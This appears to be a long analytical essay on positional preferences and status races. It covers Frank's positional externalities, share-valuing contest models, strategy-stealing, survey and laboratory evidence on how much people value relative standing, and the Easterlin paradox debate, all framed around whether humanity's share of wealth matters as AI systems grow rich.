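Running the reasons together also risks counting one reason twice. If the case for preserving humanity's share already includes security and access to land, evidence that people want to be richer than their rivals adds to the case only if they want this for some other reason. Much of the existing evidence leaves their reason unclear. Frank (2005) argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that status races arise less from envy than because many important rewards depend on relative spending. For example, a typical American family that spends less than its neighbours on housing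 ends up with below-average schools. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that many such losses are tangible economic costs, and so meet John Stuart Mill's test that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

In Frank's example, families compete for places in particular schools. AI systems have no children to send to those schools, so their wealth would impose the same cost on families only if it raised the price of housing near good schools.

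### Positional externalities and status races

An externality is an effect of someone's choice on other people that the chooser has no reason to take into account, such as pollution. A positional externality is the loss of standing that one party's gain imposes on others. Frank argues that these externalities lead people to waste resources when they care more about relative position in some areas of life than in others. In Frank's example, most people would accept a smaller house if it were bigger than everyone else's, but would not accept a shorter holiday even if everyone else's were shorter still. They therefore work too much and spend too much of their income on housing.

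In a simple example with invented numbers, two households each choose between normal and long working hours. Long hours reduce a household's leisure by 2 points but pay for a bigger house, which is worth 1 point in itself. If one house is bigger than the other, its household gains another 3 points and the other household loses 3.

| | The other works normal hours | The other works long hours |
|---|---|---|
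| **You work normal hours** | 0 | −3 |
| **You work long hours** | +2 | −1 |

Long hours score higher whatever the other household does, so both choose them and both end up at −1 instead of 0. If relative leisure matters just as much, a household also loses 3 points for having less leisure than the other and gains 3 for having more. Working long hours alone then yields −1, so neither household chooses to do it. Frank compares status races with arms races for this reason. Countries overspend on weapons because falling behind in arms is more dangerous than falling behind in consumption.

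Frank also describes cascades, in which the rich build larger houses, people slightly less rich then want larger houses too, and so on down the income scale. The median new house in the United States grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. Over roughly the same period, the median earner's income rose by about 15%, so house size grew more than twice as much as theories without relative comparisons would predict. Rising inequality is only one possible cause, however, and some families may have come to want more space for other reasons.

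*Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that positional contests become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs, though some kinds do more damage than others. If so, an economy 1,000 times larger could devote a larger share of its effort to these contests.

Valuing shares makes even an ordinary contest more wasteful. Suppose two parties own 100 units each and compete for a further 100, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on competing. If both spend *c*, one more unit of spending wins a party 100/(4*c*) units. Parties who care only about amounts stop when one more unit of spending wins just one unit, so each spends 25, wins 50, and ends up with 125. Parties who care only about shares spend until one more unit wins only half a unit, because every unit they win is also a unit their rival doesn't get. Each therefore spends 50, so together they use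 up the equivalent of the whole prize and each ends up with the 100 it started with.

An agreement to cut spending equally would help both parties in the first case, since neither would lose standing. Parties who cared only about shares would gain nothing from it, because their shares would stay at 50%. A party that is ahead may also refuse because it could lose by agreeing. *Cardinal Sins?* finds that maximising total welfare in a status race can leave the rich worse off than the race did, because the harm runs mainly from the rich to those below them, like pollution from a factory to people downstream. If AI systems were far richer than humans and cared about status, they might have little interest in ending the race.

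### Gaining share by destroying wealth

Parties who value their share can also gain by destroying what others have. Suppose one party has 40 of 100 units and its rival has 60. The first gives up 10 units to destroy 30 of its rival's. Both now have 30, so the first party's share rises from 40% to 50%, while the total falls from 100 to 60.

An attack of this kind raises the attacker's share whenever the attacker loses a smaller fraction of its wealth than the victim does. Here the attacker loses a quarter and the victim loses half. A rich attacker can therefore gain share even if it loses more units than it destroys. If the party with 60 units gave up 12 to destroy 10 of its rival's 40, it would have 48 units to the rival's 30, and its share would rise from 60% to about 62%. AI systems that valued their share and already held most resources could gain especially easily in this way.

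In Abel's formula, the party with 40 units gains from the first attack if its weight on share is above about 0.56. In the formula with a ceiling on absolute wants, where 1 unit is everything humanity owns today, a weight of about 0.07 is enough. A party with 40 times today's wealth has already satisfied nearly all its absolute wants in that formula, so losing a quarter of its wealth leaves them almost as well satisfied. Abundance can therefore make a party more willing to accept destruction, which works against Drexler's hope that abundance will encourage cooperation.

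Perhaps few people have such preferences. Experiments test this directly by letting participants pay to destroy each other's money. Concern for security can also motivate the same attack. In the ratio model of conflict, the attack raises the attacker's chance of winning a later war from 40% to 50%, so a frightened party might launch it even without caring about standing.

### What this does to strategy-stealing

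Parties who value only their shares are in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same total. When the total is 1, subtracting 1/*n* from each of the *n* payoffs makes the game zero-sum, as a commenter on *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* pointed out. Taylor's argument that a majority can keep its share by copying its rival assumes a constant-sum game, so it fits strongly positional values well.

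They also rule out gains from trade between two parties. If an AI bloc offered to cure every disease in return for half a percentage point of the world's resources, humans who valued only their share would refuse. With three or more parties, two can still gain from a deal, but only if the others lose.

Most people would presumably accept the cure, because they value amounts as well as shares. Their payoffs depend on the size of the total, so everyone can gain or lose together, and the premise of Taylor's argument no longer holds. In the destruction example, the two shares still add up to 100% after the attack, but anyone who cares about amounts has lost a great deal.

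As a result, some parties can make credible threats that others cannot. Suppose the party with 40 units values only its share and its rival values only the amount it holds. The first party demands 10 units and threatens to carry out the attack otherwise. The threat is credible because the attack and the transfer would each give it a 50% share. The rival would rather hand over 10 units and keep 50 than be left with 30. It would give up as many as 30 units to avoid the attack, so the outcome depends on bargaining. The rival cannot credibly make the same threat, because it would lose units by attacking and gain nothing it values.

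In the comments on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail into several groups. Positional values are relevant to each group.

- **Some goals make influence easier to gather.** It is easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals people can check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. "Maximise our share" is simple and easy to measure, so groups that want only this may outcompete groups with more complicated aims.
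- **The real world is not zero-sum.** Finnveden lists threats to destroy value, and groups that want others to have less and so may try to reduce the total. Small groups can also leave larger ones to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as reducing the risk of extinction. If a group with 90 units spends 9 on this and a group with 10 spends nothing, the smaller group's share rises from 10% to 11%.
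- **Humans want more than influence.** They want to stay alive and to stay in touch with the rest of the world without losing their sanity, among many other things. The desire for status among other humans belongs here too. Money that people spend on outdoing their neighbours is money they don't spend on keeping up with AI systems.

If humans valued only humanity's share, they could copy such rivals' threats and destruction, and would lose less of their share to them. But they would then keep their share partly by destroying things that people with other values want the share for.

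### When no one loses

Positional values provide one theoretical argument for preserving existing shares. If every party values only its own share, any other division is worse than the present one for at least one party.

To prove this, let the present shares be *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and the new shares be *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ. Both lists add up to 1, so the changes *t*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ add up to 0. If no party ranks the new division below the present one, no change is negative. Every change must then be 0, so every party keeps its present share.

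The proof also works if parties value the logarithm of their share, or the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's, since both increase with the share. It fails if parties value only their rank, since neither would object to a move from a 60–40 to a 90–10 split.

The result protects whatever division already exists, even one in which humanity's share has fallen to 10%. It does not favour growth, since the total does not matter to parties who value only their shares. If the parties are individual people, it also rules out every change in how humans divide wealth among themselves, including an ordinary pay rise that moves one worker ahead of another. If people value only their share of *human* wealth, the proof fixes the division among humans but does not limit how much AI systems can own.

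The result fails if even one party has different values. Suppose the total grows from 100 to 200 units and each party ends up with 100. The party that started with 40 has raised its share from 40% to 50%. The party that started with 60 has lost share but gained 40 units, so it is content if it values only amounts.

With mixed values, growth at constant shares is always a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes someone better off and no one worse off, because each party that holds anything has more units and the same standing. But constant shares are not necessary for a Pareto improvement, because a large enough gain in wealth can make up for a loss of share.

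Whether growth makes up for a smaller share depends on the weight γ that people put on share. For humans with a share *s* of the total *T*, Abel's formula becomes *s* · *T*^(1−γ). If the economy grows by a factor of *G*, humans who started with 100% are no worse off as long as they keep a share of at least 1/*G*^(1−γ).

| Weight on share (γ) | Smallest acceptable share if the economy grows by 50% | If it grows 1,000-fold |
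|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the economy grows 1,000-fold, people who care equally about the amount they have and their share of the total would accept a fall in their share to about 3%. AI systems started with nothing, so they also gain, if they have preferences at all. But in the formula with a ceiling on absolute wants, people who give share a weight of 0.4 need a share of at least 25%, no matter how much the economy grows.

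However, growth at constant shares may not be possible. Suppose the choice is between fivefold growth with humans owning everything and 1,000-fold growth with humans owning 10%. In Abel's formula, humans prefer the faster growth if the weight γ is below about 0.57 and the slower growth if it is higher. Between about 0.57 and the break-even weight of two-thirds, they prefer the slower growth even though both options would leave them better off than they are today.

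## Choice surveys and experiments on what people give up for standing

In Abel's formula, people whose weight on relative position is below two-thirds welcome a future in which they are 100 times richer and humanity's share falls to 10%. Economists have tried to measure such weights by asking people how much income they would give up to be ahead of others. Most of these choices are hypothetical, though a few experiments have used real money. The people being compared against are always human, so the results show how much people value standing, but not whether AI systems can take it from them.

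### The two-worlds surveys

The best-known survey is Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's *Is More Always Better?*, conducted at the Harvard School of Public Health and published in 1998. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town*, they gave 257 staff, faculty and students 12 questions, each a choice between two worlds. Respondents have twice as much of something as other people in the "positional" world, while in the "absolute" world they have twice as much as in the positional world but less than everyone else. For income, they chose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. The first option was chosen by 48% of respondents, who would have given up half their income to earn more than others.

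Few people made the same sacrifice for holidays. Harvard Magazine reports that 85% chose the longer vacation even though others had more. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) describes the options as one week off while others have none, or two weeks while others average four, and puts the share choosing one week at 20%. The most positional items were respondents' own attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and intelligence also ranked high. Respondents chose the positional world, with less in total but more than others, more often for a child than for themselves, and students chose it more often than faculty or staff.

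Hemenway proposed that position matters most for things that help people get something else, such as money, and least for things they enjoy directly, such as time off. On that view, much of the 48% reflects what a high relative income can get them.

Solnick and Hemenway (2005), in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, extended the method to a wider range of goods and to bads such as potholes and unpleasant dental work. People were more positional about goods than bads, and health and safety were among the least positional items. According to a reader's comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, 62% in the study chose being better dressed than others at job interviews over having better clothes in absolute terms. People could prefer this without caring about status, because only one candidate gets the job.

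The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, complained that Robert Frank's book *Luxury Fever* gave no evidence that the activities Frank wanted to tax cause more wasteful status-seeking than those he wanted to subsidise. *Mea Culpa*, which Hanson posted later the same day, said that this was true of the book but that four other articles had relevant data. Two were by Solnick and Hemenway. Another, by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), used a random sample of Swedes and found income and cars highly positional, in contrast to leisure and car safety. The correction matters because Frank's argument about waste requires position to count for more in some areas of life than in others.

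### Turning choices into a degree of positionality

A single choice shows only whether someone's concern for standing is above or below a certain level. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, used repeated choices to estimate that concern more closely. They asked Swedish students to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild, hoping the students would not think about their own circumstances.

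Suppose a student cannot decide between these two societies:

- In society A, the grandchild earns $2,500 a month and the average is $3,000.
- In society B, the grandchild earns $2,040 and the average is $2,000.

Abel's formula simplifies to *x*/*x̄*^γ, where *x* is the grandchild's income, *x̄* is the average, and γ is the weight on relative income. In this version γ is also the degree of positionality. Indifference means that

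2,500/3,000^γ = 2,040/2,000^γ

Rearranging gives 1.5^γ = 1.225, so γ = ln 1.225/ln 1.5 ≈ 0.5. About half the benefit of a small rise in income therefore comes from improved relative standing. If people instead care about the difference between incomes, satisfaction is *x* − δ*x̄*, and the same indifference gives δ = 460/1,000 = 0.46. A student's degree of positionality is below these figures if they prefer A and above them if they prefer B.

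The same calculation makes Solnick and Hemenway's result less surprising. Someone indifferent between their two incomes has 50/25^γ = 100/200^γ, so 8^γ = 2 and γ is one-third. A moderate concern for status is enough to justify giving up half one's income here, because everyone else's income falls by seven-eighths.

Alpizar and colleagues applied the method to 325 students at the University of Costa Rica, adding cars, housing, insurance and vacation. To make the choices about goods realistic, they described each good as a benefit from the grandchild's employer. They excluded inconsistent answers, which were 13.5% of the responses about income.

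| Good | Average degree (ratio) | Average degree (difference) | Students above 0.75 (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 47% |
| Cars | 0.55 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Income | 0.45 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 0.37 | 31% |
| Vacation | 0.41 | 0.36 | 31% |

The order is what Frank would expect, but the differences are modest. Insurance and vacation were surprisingly positional, which Alpizar and colleagues suggest may be an artefact. People might be expected to care more about how their car compares with others' than how their insurance does, partly because neighbours can see a car, but a questionnaire makes everyone's insurance just as visible.

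Many students were also far from these averages. For income, 44% had a degree below 0.125 and 31% had a degree of 1 or more. Only a quarter were in between, so few were close to the average of 0.45. Women, left-wing voters and students of economics, law or social science were more positional about income, and students with richer parents were less so.

The most positional group's choice is hard to explain. In the last of the seven income questions, the grandchild earns 300,000 colones a month in society A, where the average is 360,000, and 200,000 in society B, where the average is 240,000. The grandchild earns a third less in B and still has five-sixths of the average, as in A, yet 31% of the students chose B. Someone who minded the absolute gap could have a reason to choose B, but would be giving up 100,000 colones a month to narrow the gap from 60,000 to 40,000. At the other end, 22% preferred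 that others be richer even when the grandchild's own income was the same.

Alpizar and colleagues consider the possibility that some students decided early on that relative position was what mattered, or that it wasn't, and then stopped looking at the numbers. They also suggest that people may want to see themselves as caring about status, or as not caring about it. When they removed students who had chosen the same society for every good, the average degree rose to 0.60 for cars and 0.63 for housing, and fell to 0.38 for insurance and vacation. The ranking of goods is therefore fairly secure, but the levels depend on whether those students are included.

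### How far the answers agree

Later surveys have repeated the income question in other forms. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people in Germany, far more than most earlier studies, which mainly used small classroom surveys or convenience samples. *Standing in Others' Shoes* covers income, luxury cars, working hours and poverty rates. The "threshold" in this table is the degree of positionality above which someone should choose the positional option.

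| Survey | Threshold | Chose the positional option for income |
|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway (1998) | 0.33 | 48% |
| Solnick and Hemenway (2005), $50,000 or $100,000 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Solnick and Hemenway (2005), $200,000 or $400,000 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Alpizar and colleagues | 0.25 | 52% |
| *Standing in Others' Shoes* | 0.25 | 61% |
| *Standing in Others' Shoes* | 0.75 | 43% |
| Behringer and colleagues | 0.26 | 33% |

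With thresholds of about a quarter, the positional share ranges from 33% to 61% across surveys. The gap may come partly from who took part and partly from the answer options. Behringer and colleagues let people say they had no preference, an option that a two-way question doesn't give to someone who finds the choice pointless. Raising the threshold in *Standing in Others' Shoes* from 0.25 to 0.75 changed the share much less than using a different survey did. Most people who chose the positional option there would have chosen it at almost any threshold offered.

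Surveys agree much more on which goods are positional. In Germany, income had the highest share of positional answers at 32.8%, just ahead of a child's IQ, while leisure had 25.3% and debt 16.4%. A child's IQ was the only item with more positional answers than absolute ones. *Standing in Others' Shoes* reports 56% for a luxury car, 52% for income and 39% for working hours.

Behringer and colleagues also tested whether positional answers are related to comparing oneself with others, which earlier studies had assumed. They asked respondents how far they agreed with statements such as "I never consider my situation in life relative to that of other people." Those who compared themselves more were more likely to choose the positional option for every item except debt, and the link was strongest for IQ and income. Controlling for satisfaction with income, belief in hard work and views on growth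 and the environment hardly changed the link, except for leisure, where it became statistically insignificant. For leisure, people who believed that hard work pays were more likely to pick the world with longer hours, perhaps because they simply wanted to work.

So the questions detect social comparison, but they don't show why people compare. Bogaerts and Pandelaere (2013), in *Less is more*, found that position matters more in areas where people need a comparison to judge an outcome at all. An IQ score is the clearest case, since it measures how someone performs relative to other people. A preference for a child with a relatively high IQ may therefore be weak evidence of envy. This fits Rayo and Becker's view that people use comparison to find out how well they have done.

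### What respondents may have in mind

Respondents in these surveys are usually told that the two worlds have the same prices and differ only in incomes. Such a pair of worlds is hard to imagine, so a respondent who chooses to be relatively rich may only want to avoid being outbid for a house near a good school, as in Frank's example, or having less say in politics.

Readers of Overcoming Bias disagreed about exactly this. One argued that $50,000 buys more when others have $25,000 than $100,000 does when others have $200,000, because the world's output is fixed and money only determines how people divide it. Another objected that the question holds prices constant, so the second world must be richer. The second reader was right about the wording, but a respondent who reasoned like the first would have chosen the positional world purely to consume more.

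A choice between two worlds also cannot separate the desire to be ahead from a desire for fairness. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine about a party at which his five-year-old son received three presents and another boy received five. The son said he would have preferred one present each, so he was willing to give up two presents to be equal, not to get ahead. Some later surveys therefore add a third world, in which everyone has as little as the respondent has in the positional world. Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, offered this third option to a sample of Americans, 1,119 of whom gave complete answers, and counted respondents as positional only if they chose to be ahead.

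Mageli mainly wanted to find out whether the details of the questions change the answers. People may hide envy when they choose for themselves, in which case ordinary surveys understate positional concern. In one test, Mageli randomly assigned people to choose for themselves or for an imaginary grandchild. Choosing for a grandchild made people more positional about housing but had little effect otherwise, which is somewhat reassuring about the estimates from Sweden and Costa Rica.

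Hypothetical questions may instead overstate how much people would give up for standing. Loomis (2014) reports in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* that people sometimes say they would pay more for something than they actually do, and respondents lose nothing by giving up half of an imaginary income. Bogaerts and Pandelaere also found that making comparisons puts people in a competitive frame of mind, so a survey that shows other people's incomes beside the respondent's own may produce some of the concern it is meant to measure.

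### Experiments with real money

Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested whether people would give up money to reduce other people's in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Participants in a laboratory won money by betting, and some also received extra money. Each could then anonymously "burn" other participants' winnings, at a price of up to 25 cents of their own for each dollar destroyed. Nearly two-thirds burned somebody's money, and the richest participants lost the most.

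This result can be compared with the surveys because the prices are similar. In Solnick and Hemenway's income question, choosing the positional world costs the respondent $50,000 and lowers the average income of others by $175,000, or about 29 cents for each dollar others lose. A majority of people in the laboratory made a similar trade with small sums, and about half of the Harvard respondents said they would make it with large ones.

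Burning at these prices can also raise the burner's share, which makes it a small-scale version of the attack in which a party gains share while the total falls. Suppose four participants have $100 each and one gives up $10 to destroy $40 of the others' money. The burner now has $90 out of $350, or 25.7% instead of 25%. In a group of four equals, burning raises the burner's share whenever it costs less than a third of what it destroys.

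But concern for share is only one explanation. Participants knew that others could burn their money, so some may have been retaliating in advance. Many also seemed to care whether the victim deserved the money, and the experiment had given some people an unearned advantage. If participants burned money to correct an unfair windfall, the experiment would suggest that people's attitude to AI wealth depends on how the AI systems acquired it. Participants also had little else to do at that stage, and destroying a few dollars in a laboratory is very different from destroying a livelihood.

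#### Buying a status symbol

For *Status Goods* (2018), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues worked with an Indonesian bank that sold platinum credit cards to high-income customers. To separate the appeal of the card's prestige from that of its practical benefits, the bank offered some customers the platinum card and others the same benefits on an ordinary-looking card. About 21% accepted the platinum card and 14% accepted the plain one. The difference of 7 percentage points measures demand for the platinum look. Freer and colleagues note that customers used the cards mainly where other people could see them.

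This is better evidence that people want status than a questionnaire would be, because the customers were making a real decision about their own finances. Still, most customers turned down both offers, and of those who took the platinum card, perhaps two-thirds would have taken the benefits without the prestige. Even the remaining third may have hoped that the card would get them better service or useful contacts.

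The laboratory experiment with digital decals removes those practical advantages. Freer and colleagues also varied whether participants knew who their peers were. Participants spent more and kept spending for longer when they could identify each other, so part of the motive was to impress a particular audience. But anonymous participants also bought decals, which suggests that some people care how they compare with others even when nobody will think better of them for it. Seeing others' purchases mainly increased the number of people who bought any decals.

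The decals therefore come closest to isolating a positional value. They also show how much such values depend on an audience. An AI system could own a vast amount without appearing where people show each other their cards or decals.

### Whether people want status for its own sake

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and several other fields, and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental rather than just a means to other things. People's happiness, self-esteem and health appear to depend on the status others give them. People also closely watch who has status, choose settings where they will have more of it, and react strongly when they might lose it. The pattern appears across cultures, ages and personalities, and the desire for status is more than a need to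 belong.

Some theorists doubt that status is a basic motive, and several well-known lists of basic motives leave it out. One of their better arguments is that money and power do not strongly predict happiness. Anderson and colleagues answer that money and power are not status. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone who seems able and willing to help them. A boss who got the job through family connections can have power over staff who do not respect him. In one university research group, status depended on technical skill, not income.

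This answer supports the status motive but somewhat weakens the argument for preserving humanity's share. If people fundamentally need respect, resources matter only as far as they earn it. According to Anderson and colleagues, income earns respect only for people who have more than those around them, such as neighbours, friends and colleagues. A millionaire among other millionaires gets no extra respect for being rich. Clearer evidence of a need for respect is therefore less relevant to anyone's fraction of the world's wealth.

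The definition does allow AI systems to compete for status, because people defer to those whose advice they want. If people began taking their questions to AI systems instead of to doctors or older relatives, the doctors and relatives would lose status. That loss would result from what the systems can do, so keeping humanity's share of resources at 100% would neither prevent nor reverse it.

Even a fundamental desire can have practical uses. Anderson and colleagues point out that high status brings influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources, and that evolution may have favoured the desire for status for that reason. Practical motives seem prominent in everyday comparisons of income. *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* (Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,642 Finns in mid-career and let some of them choose a group in which to learn their true income rank.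 31.9% said they suspected their income was low and wanted to check, twice as many as expected to find it high, which suggests they were not mainly looking for a pleasant surprise. 20.2% said they planned to use the information, and those who suspected a low rank were also more likely to be thinking of changing jobs.

Metsälampi and colleagues conclude that people look for such information mainly to act on it, though learning their rank did affect how satisfied people felt soon afterwards. A worker who knows a colleague's salary can use it to ask for a rise, but knowing how much an AI system owns would rarely help anyone in the same way.

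### From present incomes to vast wealth

The highest income offered in any of the questions above is $400,000 a year, but the opening example makes everyone 100 times richer. Standing could matter more at that level, because people would hardly miss half of a very large income. The two income questions from 2005 suggest this. Both have the same threshold of one-third, so someone who puts a fixed weight on standing should answer them the same way. But the positional share rose from 33% to 48% when all the incomes were four times larger.

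Mageli notes that the comparison is weakened by asking the same people both questions in a non-random order. Mageli's own survey randomly assigned people to low, medium or high amounts, with the high amounts again four times the low ones. The level affected answers about income and exam scores, but had little effect on answers about housing or vacation. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) suggests the opposite trend for income, because it finds that relative income matters less to life satisfaction in rich countries than in poor ones. In any case, answers across a fourfold range are a poor guide to answers across a hundredfold range.

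Even if the weights stayed the same, the surveys would still allow a wide range of answers to the original question. Suppose the Costa Rican students cared as much about humanity's share of all wealth as about a grandchild's income relative to the average. At their average weight of 0.45, the future in the opening example is about 4.5 times as good as today under Abel's formula. But between 35% and 43% of the students had weights above the break-even point of two-thirds, and would count that future as a loss.

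Most of that minority are the 31% who accepted a one-third pay cut for no gain in relative income. If their answers reflect what they want, a large part of the population might object to becoming 100 times richer on these terms. But if they were following a rule of thumb, the remaining objectors make up 4% to 12% of the sample.

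## Life-satisfaction data and natural experiments on relative income

Economists can also measure how much standing matters without asking people to choose between imaginary worlds. They use large surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives, often from 0 to 10, and compare the answers with respondents' incomes and those of the people around them. If people care about their relative position, they should be less satisfied when others get richer and their own income stays the same.

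### The Easterlin paradox

Richard Easterlin was the first economist to study data on self-reported happiness. In a 1974 article, he found that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones. Yet average happiness in the United States had changed little overall since the Second World War, rising and then falling, while the country became much richer.

The claim has changed as more data have arrived. Easterlin and O'Connor (2025), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, extend it from people to countries, holding that at any one time richer people and richer countries are happier, but happiness does not trend upwards as incomes grow. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends a version in which countries with faster long-run growth do not have faster-rising happiness. This version allows happiness to rise, as it has in most countries with long records, but O'Connor attributes the rise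 to something other than growth.

Social comparison would produce this pattern. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

*S* = *a* · ln *y* − *b* · ln *ȳ*

where *y* is their income, *ȳ* is the average income in their country, *a* is the benefit of their own income and *b* is the harm from other people's. Everyone in a country faces the same average at any one time, so richer people are more satisfied. If all incomes double, satisfaction rises by (*a* − *b*) · ln 2, which is zero when *b* equals *a*. The ratio *b*/*a* is the degree of positionality that the choice surveys try to measure.

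Comparison with compatriots cannot fully explain happiness, though. If *b* equalled *a*, people in rich countries would be no happier than people in poor ones, but they are happier. Easterlin attributed this difference to some countries having a head start. As O'Connor explains it, the countries of north-western Europe that industrialised first also had strong institutions and good education, and were the first to protect workers and build safety nets. Happiness then rose in different countries in the same order as they industrialised, without depending directly on income. Another possibility is that people enjoy living in a country that is ahead of others, which Clark and colleagues represent by adding a term for national success to their formula. We cannot tell from differences between countries which explanation is right, but the second would make a group's share matter to its members.

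### The challenge and Easterlin's reply

Stevenson and Wolfers argued in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008) that the Easterlin paradox came from having too little data. With more countries and several decades of surveys, they found that people in richer countries were happier, and they found no income level above which this stopped being true. Happiness also rose within countries as their economies grew.

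In the formula above, comparing individuals within a country measures *a*, while comparing countries measures *a* − *b*. Stevenson and Wolfers found that the two were similar, which implies that *b* is small. They concluded that absolute income plays a clear role in happiness and relative income a more limited one. In *Does Relative Income Matter?*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell reached different conclusions about changes over time in advanced countries. They pointed out that the evidence against them was largely cross-sectional and mostly included poorer countries as well.

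Easterlin replied in *Paradox Lost?* (2017) that the critics had mixed short-term and long-term growth. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers with the economy. If a country's surveys begin at the bottom of a slump and end in a boom, both income and happiness will have risen, even if happiness has only returned to its old level. Easterlin argued that including such cases makes an otherwise flat relationship slope upward.

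Eastern Europe is the main example. Incomes collapsed there when communism ended, and happiness probably fell too, but in countries such as Slovenia the surveys began only after the fall. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore analyse 13 of these countries separately. They have good reason to, but not every researcher does the same, so the result depends partly on which countries' experience a researcher judges to be typical.

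O'Connor also disputes the common view that growth makes people happier until their basic needs are met. Nigeria's income per person was below $1,000 in 1990 and more than quintupled by 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. In India, satisfaction stagnated despite fast growth. The long-run relationship between growth and happiness was weaker across 71 less-developed countries than across developed ones, and it was not statistically significant in either group.

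### Where the dispute stands

*The Easterlin paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2024) uses Gallup surveys from over 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. Among individuals, doubling income is associated with about 0.3 more points of well-being out of 10, which corresponds to *a* = 0.4. The simple relationship across countries is stronger, at 0.6. If people comparing their incomes with their compatriots' were the only complication, the relationship across countries should have been weaker than the one among individuals.

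The results change when they control for social conditions such as health and social support. In rich countries, income then has no significant effect, whether they compare countries or follow them over time. In low-income countries it raises happiness in both analyses, and in middle-income countries the results are mixed. These controls may hide some of the benefit of income, since money can buy better health. In the 2026 version, Oparina and colleagues accordingly describe income as having no "independent" effect in rich countries. O'Connor treats the result for low-income countries as a short-run relationship, which would not contradict the paradox.

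Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. Clark and Senik (2010), in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, described the central question as whether the correlation is "too small to matter". O'Connor reports that even on the largest estimate, raising annual growth by one percentage point would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Over that century, the extra growth would make people about 2.7 times richer than they would otherwise have been. Oparina and colleagues' figure for individuals implies that the same increase in income would raise happiness by only 0.4 points. The largest estimate in support of the paradox therefore implies an effect of income more than twice as large as the ordinary difference between richer and poorer people. Slow growth explains much of the 100 years, though O'Connor can still say that the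 estimates are statistically uncertain and that most are smaller.

As of 2026, researchers broadly agree that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but still disagree about whether long-run growth makes people happier. If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, *b*/*a* is small. If the paradox holds and comparison explains it, *b*/*a* is close to 1. The paradox could also hold for other reasons. O'Connor lists pollution, congestion, weaker social ties and rising inequality among the harms that may cancel the benefits of growth. If they do, flat satisfaction is not evidence that people care about their relative position.

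#### Whether people feel no better or grade more strictly

Reported life satisfaction could also stay flat because people change how they use the scale. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, distinguish this rescaling from the hedonic treadmill. On the hedonic treadmill, people get used to better lives and feel no more satisfied than before. With rescaling, they feel more satisfied but rate their lives more strictly, because the best life they can imagine has improved too.

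Prati and Senik estimate rescaling from people's memories. Suppose someone rated their life a 7 five years ago, rates it a 7 today, and says today that their life five years ago was a 6. They may have forgotten how good life felt, or they may remember it correctly but be rating it on a stricter scale. In the second case, their life has improved even though their rating hasn't changed. Prati and Senik allow for memory errors and use the remaining discrepancy to correct the life-satisfaction series. For the United States between 1959 and 2008, the corrected figures rise more or less in parallel with income per person, depending on what they assume about how the scale shifts, and the Easterlin paradox disappears.

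The correction assumes rescaling, so it doesn't prove that Americans became happier. Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has definitively separated rescaling from the treadmill, but they do have some evidence of rescaling. Most of their respondents thought the meaning of 0 and 10 had changed for them, and life events explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in the corrected scores as in the ordinary ones. In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, while the corrected index shows a large fall.

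Rescaling complicates any study of comparison. Prati and Senik describe research by Stillman and colleagues (2015) on a lottery for the right to migrate to New Zealand. The winners' real incomes rose a great deal, and they rated their new position above their position before moving, but they scored no higher on well-being than unsuccessful applicants. Stillman and colleagues attributed this to rescaling. But the migrants might equally have started comparing themselves with New Zealanders and felt poor.

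### Studies that isolate comparison

National averages of life satisfaction change for too many reasons to settle whether people are less satisfied when others earn more. Better evidence comes from cases where other people's incomes, or what a person knows about them, change while that person's own income stays the same.

#### Neighbours' earnings

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) uses a survey of Americans interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s. Luttmer matched their answers with average earnings in their local areas, which typically had over 100,000 inhabitants. Among people with the same income, those in higher-earning areas were less happy. A rise in the earnings of these "neighbours" lowered happiness by roughly as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. In the formula, this means *b* is about equal to *a*, so people in an area become no happier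 if they all get richer together.

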